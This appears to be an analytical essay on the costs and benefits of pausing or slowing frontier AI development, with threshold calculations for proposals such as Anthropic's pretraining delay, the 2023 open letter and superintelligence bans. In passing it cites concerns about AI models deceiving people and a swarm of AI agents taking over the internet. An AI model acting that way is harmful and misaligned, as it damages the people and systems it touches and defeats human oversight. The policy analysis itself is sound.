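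On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and security. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January.

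In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he adds that this is probably a little too low. For a delay of two and a half days, the threshold is 0.013 percentage points even in Bostrom's model, so a one in 7,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe would be enough. Amodei gave no figure for the risk removed, but the engineers he moved to safety work might well have achieved a reduction that small.

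Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Lifland expects that 14-day waits throughout the period when AI rapidly improves itself would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The second delay is longer, presumably because each new generation of models adds another wait. Superintelligence would come later still, so the waits might postpone it by more than four weeks.

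### Slowing the whole industry

The best-known proposal for a pause is the open letter of March 2023. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. A six-month pause might have delayed superintelligence by six months, or somewhat less if research on chips and algorithms had continued.

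The signatories did not estimate how much risk the pause would remove. Amodei (2026) thinks it would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to make AI safer was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the pause would not have been worth the delay for anyone who counts only people alive today, since it had to remove 0.3 points of risk. It might still have been worthwhile for someone concerned about background risk, for whom a one in 2,500 chance that those six months would prevent a catastrophe was enough.

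Amodei believes the situation changed in 2026, because people can learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He doesn't say by how much, and the risk he describes includes more than existential catastrophe. For example, he worries about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which humanity would survive.

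But suppose a two-year delay removed a third of the existential risk. The original risk would have to be above 0.6% for the delay to be worthwhile to someone who wants to offset background risk, above 4.4% for someone who counts today's deaths, and above 13% in Bostrom's model. Amodei's claim therefore makes a strong case for a delay to people who think the risk is 20%, but a weak one to people who care mainly about the living and think it is 2%.

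A delay of one or two years would also require developers outside the United States to take part. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers were nine months behind and carried on, a two-year slowdown in the United States would delay the first superintelligence by at most nine months, and Chinese developers would then build it. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed only to the first, which would hardly slow development.

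In November Amodei went further and called for American legislation. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but he wants companies to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). One of his proposals is a compulsory waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and he stresses that the uncertainty is large.

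The table gives the thresholds for these proposals at a transition risk of 20%. It leaves out lost galaxies, for which every threshold is below 0.00000003 points.

| Proposal | Delay if it works as intended | Points needed for background risk | For today's deaths | In Bostrom's model | Reduction its supporters claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Up to six months | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.97 | No figure |
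| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Two weeks at most | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.074 | No figure |
| Amodei's call, September 2026 | One to two years | 0.08–0.16 | 0.61–1.2 | 2.0–4.0 | "Greatly reduce" |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | Two to three days | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.013 | No figure |
| Compulsory waiting period of 60–90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.02–0.03 | 0.18–0.25 | 0.56–0.81 | No figure |

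Lifland thinks Amodei's measures are far too small. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

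This plan depends on the negotiations succeeding. Suppose they take six months and, if they succeed, lead to a ten-year slowdown that removes ten points of risk. For someone concerned about background risk, that reduction exceeds the slowdown's threshold by about 9.2 points, so waiting six months is worthwhile if the chance of a deal is above about 0.4%. For someone who counts today's deaths, it exceeds the threshold by only 3.7 points, and the chance must be above 8%. In Bostrom's model, a ten-year slowdown is never worthwhile at a 20% risk, so neither are the negotiations. These figures ignore any ground that American companies would lose to China in the meantime.

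In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their concern that no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground to its competitors. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) notes that the methods would be used only if a slowdown becomes necessary, so the letter itself proposes no delay. The full text, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives neither a length for a slowdown nor an estimate of the risk.

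The threshold for the letter is close to zero, because preparing for a slowdown postpones nothing. Suppose the tools raised the chance of a well-timed two-year slowdown by five percentage points, and the slowdown would remove five points of risk. For someone who counts today's deaths, the slowdown is worth 3.8 points after subtracting its threshold of 1.2, so raising its chance by five percentage points is worth 0.19 points. The same tools could also make a badly timed pause easier to impose, which is a better reason to hesitate over the letter than the delay.

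### Bans without a fixed end

Some proposals specify a condition instead of a length. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on common limits for their models and not exceed them until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he specified neither the first limit nor a start date.

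Nobody knows how long it would take to meet these conditions, so the calculation has to run the other way. If meeting a condition would lower the risk by a certain amount, there is a longest wait that is still worthwhile:

| Risk before and after the wait | Longest wait, background risk | Longest wait, deaths of people now alive | Longest wait, Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | 118 years | 12 years | 5 years |
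| From 20% to zero | 223 years | 20 years | 9 years |
| From 95% to 10% | 2,900 years | 73 years | 148 years |

In the third column, the death rate rises as today's population ages. Bostrom's rate starts higher but stays constant, so his model allows a longer wait only in the last row. If losing galaxies were the only harm from delay, all of these waits could exceed 500 million years.

The signatories of the October 2025 statement did not estimate how much risk the prohibition would remove, but requiring scientific consensus on safety before lifting it implies that very little would remain. Someone who puts the initial risk at 20% and counts only people alive today should therefore support the prohibition if they expect scientists to reach consensus within about 20 years. Someone who wants the reduction in risk to offset the background risk during the delay could wait two centuries. The signatories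 also require public support, and waiting for it after scientists agree would add delay without making the technology safer.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, which would restrict how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities and require new safeguards at each step. How much people would lose from the delay depends on where the limit begins. If systems just above human ability could already cure most diseases, people now alive would lose little while developers waited for permission to go further.

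Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date. Bostrom reports that they think building superintelligence with present methods would almost certainly end in doom, but that they still seem to favour building it eventually, with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses. Those people would have to be born and grow up first, so the delay would probably last at least two or three decades.

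If launching advanced AI today carried a 20% existential risk, a fifty-year ban could never benefit people now alive on balance, since about two thirds of them would die before it ended. At a 95% risk, the ban would need to lower the risk by only about ten percentage points, because a launch today would save just 5% of people now alive in expectation. A launch 73 years from now with a 10% risk would save about as many, although 94% of them would be dead by then. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore defend a long ban without appealing to future generations, provided readers accept their estimate of the risk and believe that decades of work would lower it a great deal.

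Their estimate also makes the danger of a permanent ban less important. On the impersonal view, a treaty that lowered the risk from 95% to 10% would be worthwhile even if there were a 94% chance that governments never lifted it.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If the ban were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, and in Bostrom's model people now alive should prefer it to an immediate launch only if the launch carried a risk above 97%. But the actual delay would last only until Congress repealed the ban or a developer beyond the reach of American law built superintelligence.

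### Two published calculations

Two calculations on LessWrong reach opposite verdicts on a pause, mainly because their authors assume very different delay costs.

The first author supports a pause and compares superintelligence in 2034 with superintelligence in 2100. They assume a 50% chance of success in 2034 and a 70% chance in 2100. They value success at $10²⁶, about a trillion times the Earth's present output, and subtract $10²⁴ for the delay. They set the value of a future in which AI never surpasses humans at zero and the value of failure at −$10¹⁸. The expected value is then about $5 × 10²⁵ for 2034 and about $7 × 10²⁵ for 2100.

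The loss from delay is 1% over 66 years, or about 0.015% a year. That is about 800,000 times the annual loss of galaxies, but about a seventh of the annual background risk. By the paper's estimates, the pause needs to remove half a percentage point of risk to be worth the delay, and it removes 20 percentage points.

The author treats the years until 2100 as free of other existential risks. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 6.4% chance of an existential catastrophe from another source during the wait, and the threshold rises to about 4 points. The conclusion would change only if background risk were above about 0.5% a year, five times Ord's total. A commenter raised the possibility of collapse without AI, and the author predicted that including it wouldn't affect the conclusion. That is correct as long as the 20-point reduction in risk is realistic, but the author offers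 little evidence for it beyond the general claim that more time helps safety research catch up.

The author's claim that no reasonable numbers would reverse the verdict is wrong if only people alive at the earlier launch date count. Almost 90% of those alive in 2034 would die before 2100, so a launch in 2100 with a 70% chance of success would save about 8% of them in expectation, compared with 50% for a launch in 2034. On this view, cutting the risk from 50% to 30% justifies a delay of up to about 26 years. The commenter who raised the possibility of collapse also objected that AIs that replaced humanity might have value of their own. With background risk included, the verdict would reverse if the AIs' civilisation were worth at least about two thirds as much as a successful future.

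The second calculation compares expected deaths with and without a pause, assuming that superintelligence is 40 years away and that a ten-year pause would halve the risk from 10% to 5%. At 60 million deaths a year, 2.4 billion people would die in 40 years and 3 billion in 50. Multiplying each risk by the world population of 8 billion adds 800 million expected deaths without a pause and 400 million with one. The totals are 3.2 billion without a pause and 3.4 billion with one, so pausing leads to 200 million more expected deaths, and the author doesn't favour it.

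Here each year of delay means the deaths of 0.75% of the population, close to today's death rate. The 40 years before the pause don't affect the result, because they add the same 2.4 billion deaths to both totals. The result also roughly agrees with the threshold. At a 10% risk, a ten-year pause must remove 7.1 points of risk to be worth the delay, which is more than the five points this pause removes.

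The author then considers the loss of humanity's future separately. They would spend 1,000 units of effort to lower the chance of 200 million deaths by one percentage point, but only ten to lower the chance of humanity peacefully dying out by the same amount. This implies that the end of humanity is as bad as two million deaths. The pause costs 600 million lives and saves 400 million in expectation, so it would break even if a catastrophe were 1.5 times as bad as the deaths it caused. For that to be true, the loss of humanity's future would have to be as bad as four billion deaths, which is 2,000 times the author's figure but far less than Greenblatt's multiple of 350 implies.

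Another mistake in the calculation favours the pause. It assumes that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people 40 years from now, but about half of the people alive today will have died by then, and the rest of the population will have been born since. If we count only people alive today, we should halve the catastrophe's toll and allow for the high death rate of an ageing population. The pause would then lead to about a billion extra deaths among them. The calculation's figure of 200 million is roughly right if we count everybody alive at the time.

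### Common errors

People often confuse relative reductions in risk with absolute ones. A two-year pause that halves the risk removes ten percentage points if the risk is 20% and one point if it is 2%. For someone who counts today's deaths, the pause is easily worthwhile in the first case, where it must remove 1.2 points, but not in the second, where it must remove 1.5. The distinction matters because estimates of the risk differ so widely. In a critique of the July letter that thezvi quotes, Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. The phrase "a 1% reduction" is ambiguous in the same way. Starting from 20%, it could mean a fall to 19%, which offsets 12 years of background risk, or to 19.8%, which offsets two and a half.

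Treating a pause by one company as a global delay exaggerates both its harm and its benefit. A six-week halt in pretraining can postpone dangerous capabilities by only three days, and safer methods at one company don't protect anyone from its rivals. Suppose that a company has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, that its system would carry a 20% risk, and that its rivals' systems would carry 25%. The total risk is 23.5%. If the company pauses and lowers its own risk to 19%, the total falls by 0.3 points. But if the pause also reduces its chance of being first from 30% to 25%, the total is 23.5%, the same as without a pause.

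Other arguments omit the risk that remains without superintelligence. Soares writes that if experts disagreed in this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. But closing a bridge only gives commuters a longer drive, while a world without superintelligence loses 62 million people a year and remains exposed to engineered pandemics. If the transition risk is 2%, the bottom of his range, background risk alone makes a pause of more than about 20 years a mistake, even if the pause ends in perfect safety. If only people alive today count, the limit is two and a half years. At a transition risk of 90%, the two limits rise to about 2,300 years and 68 years.
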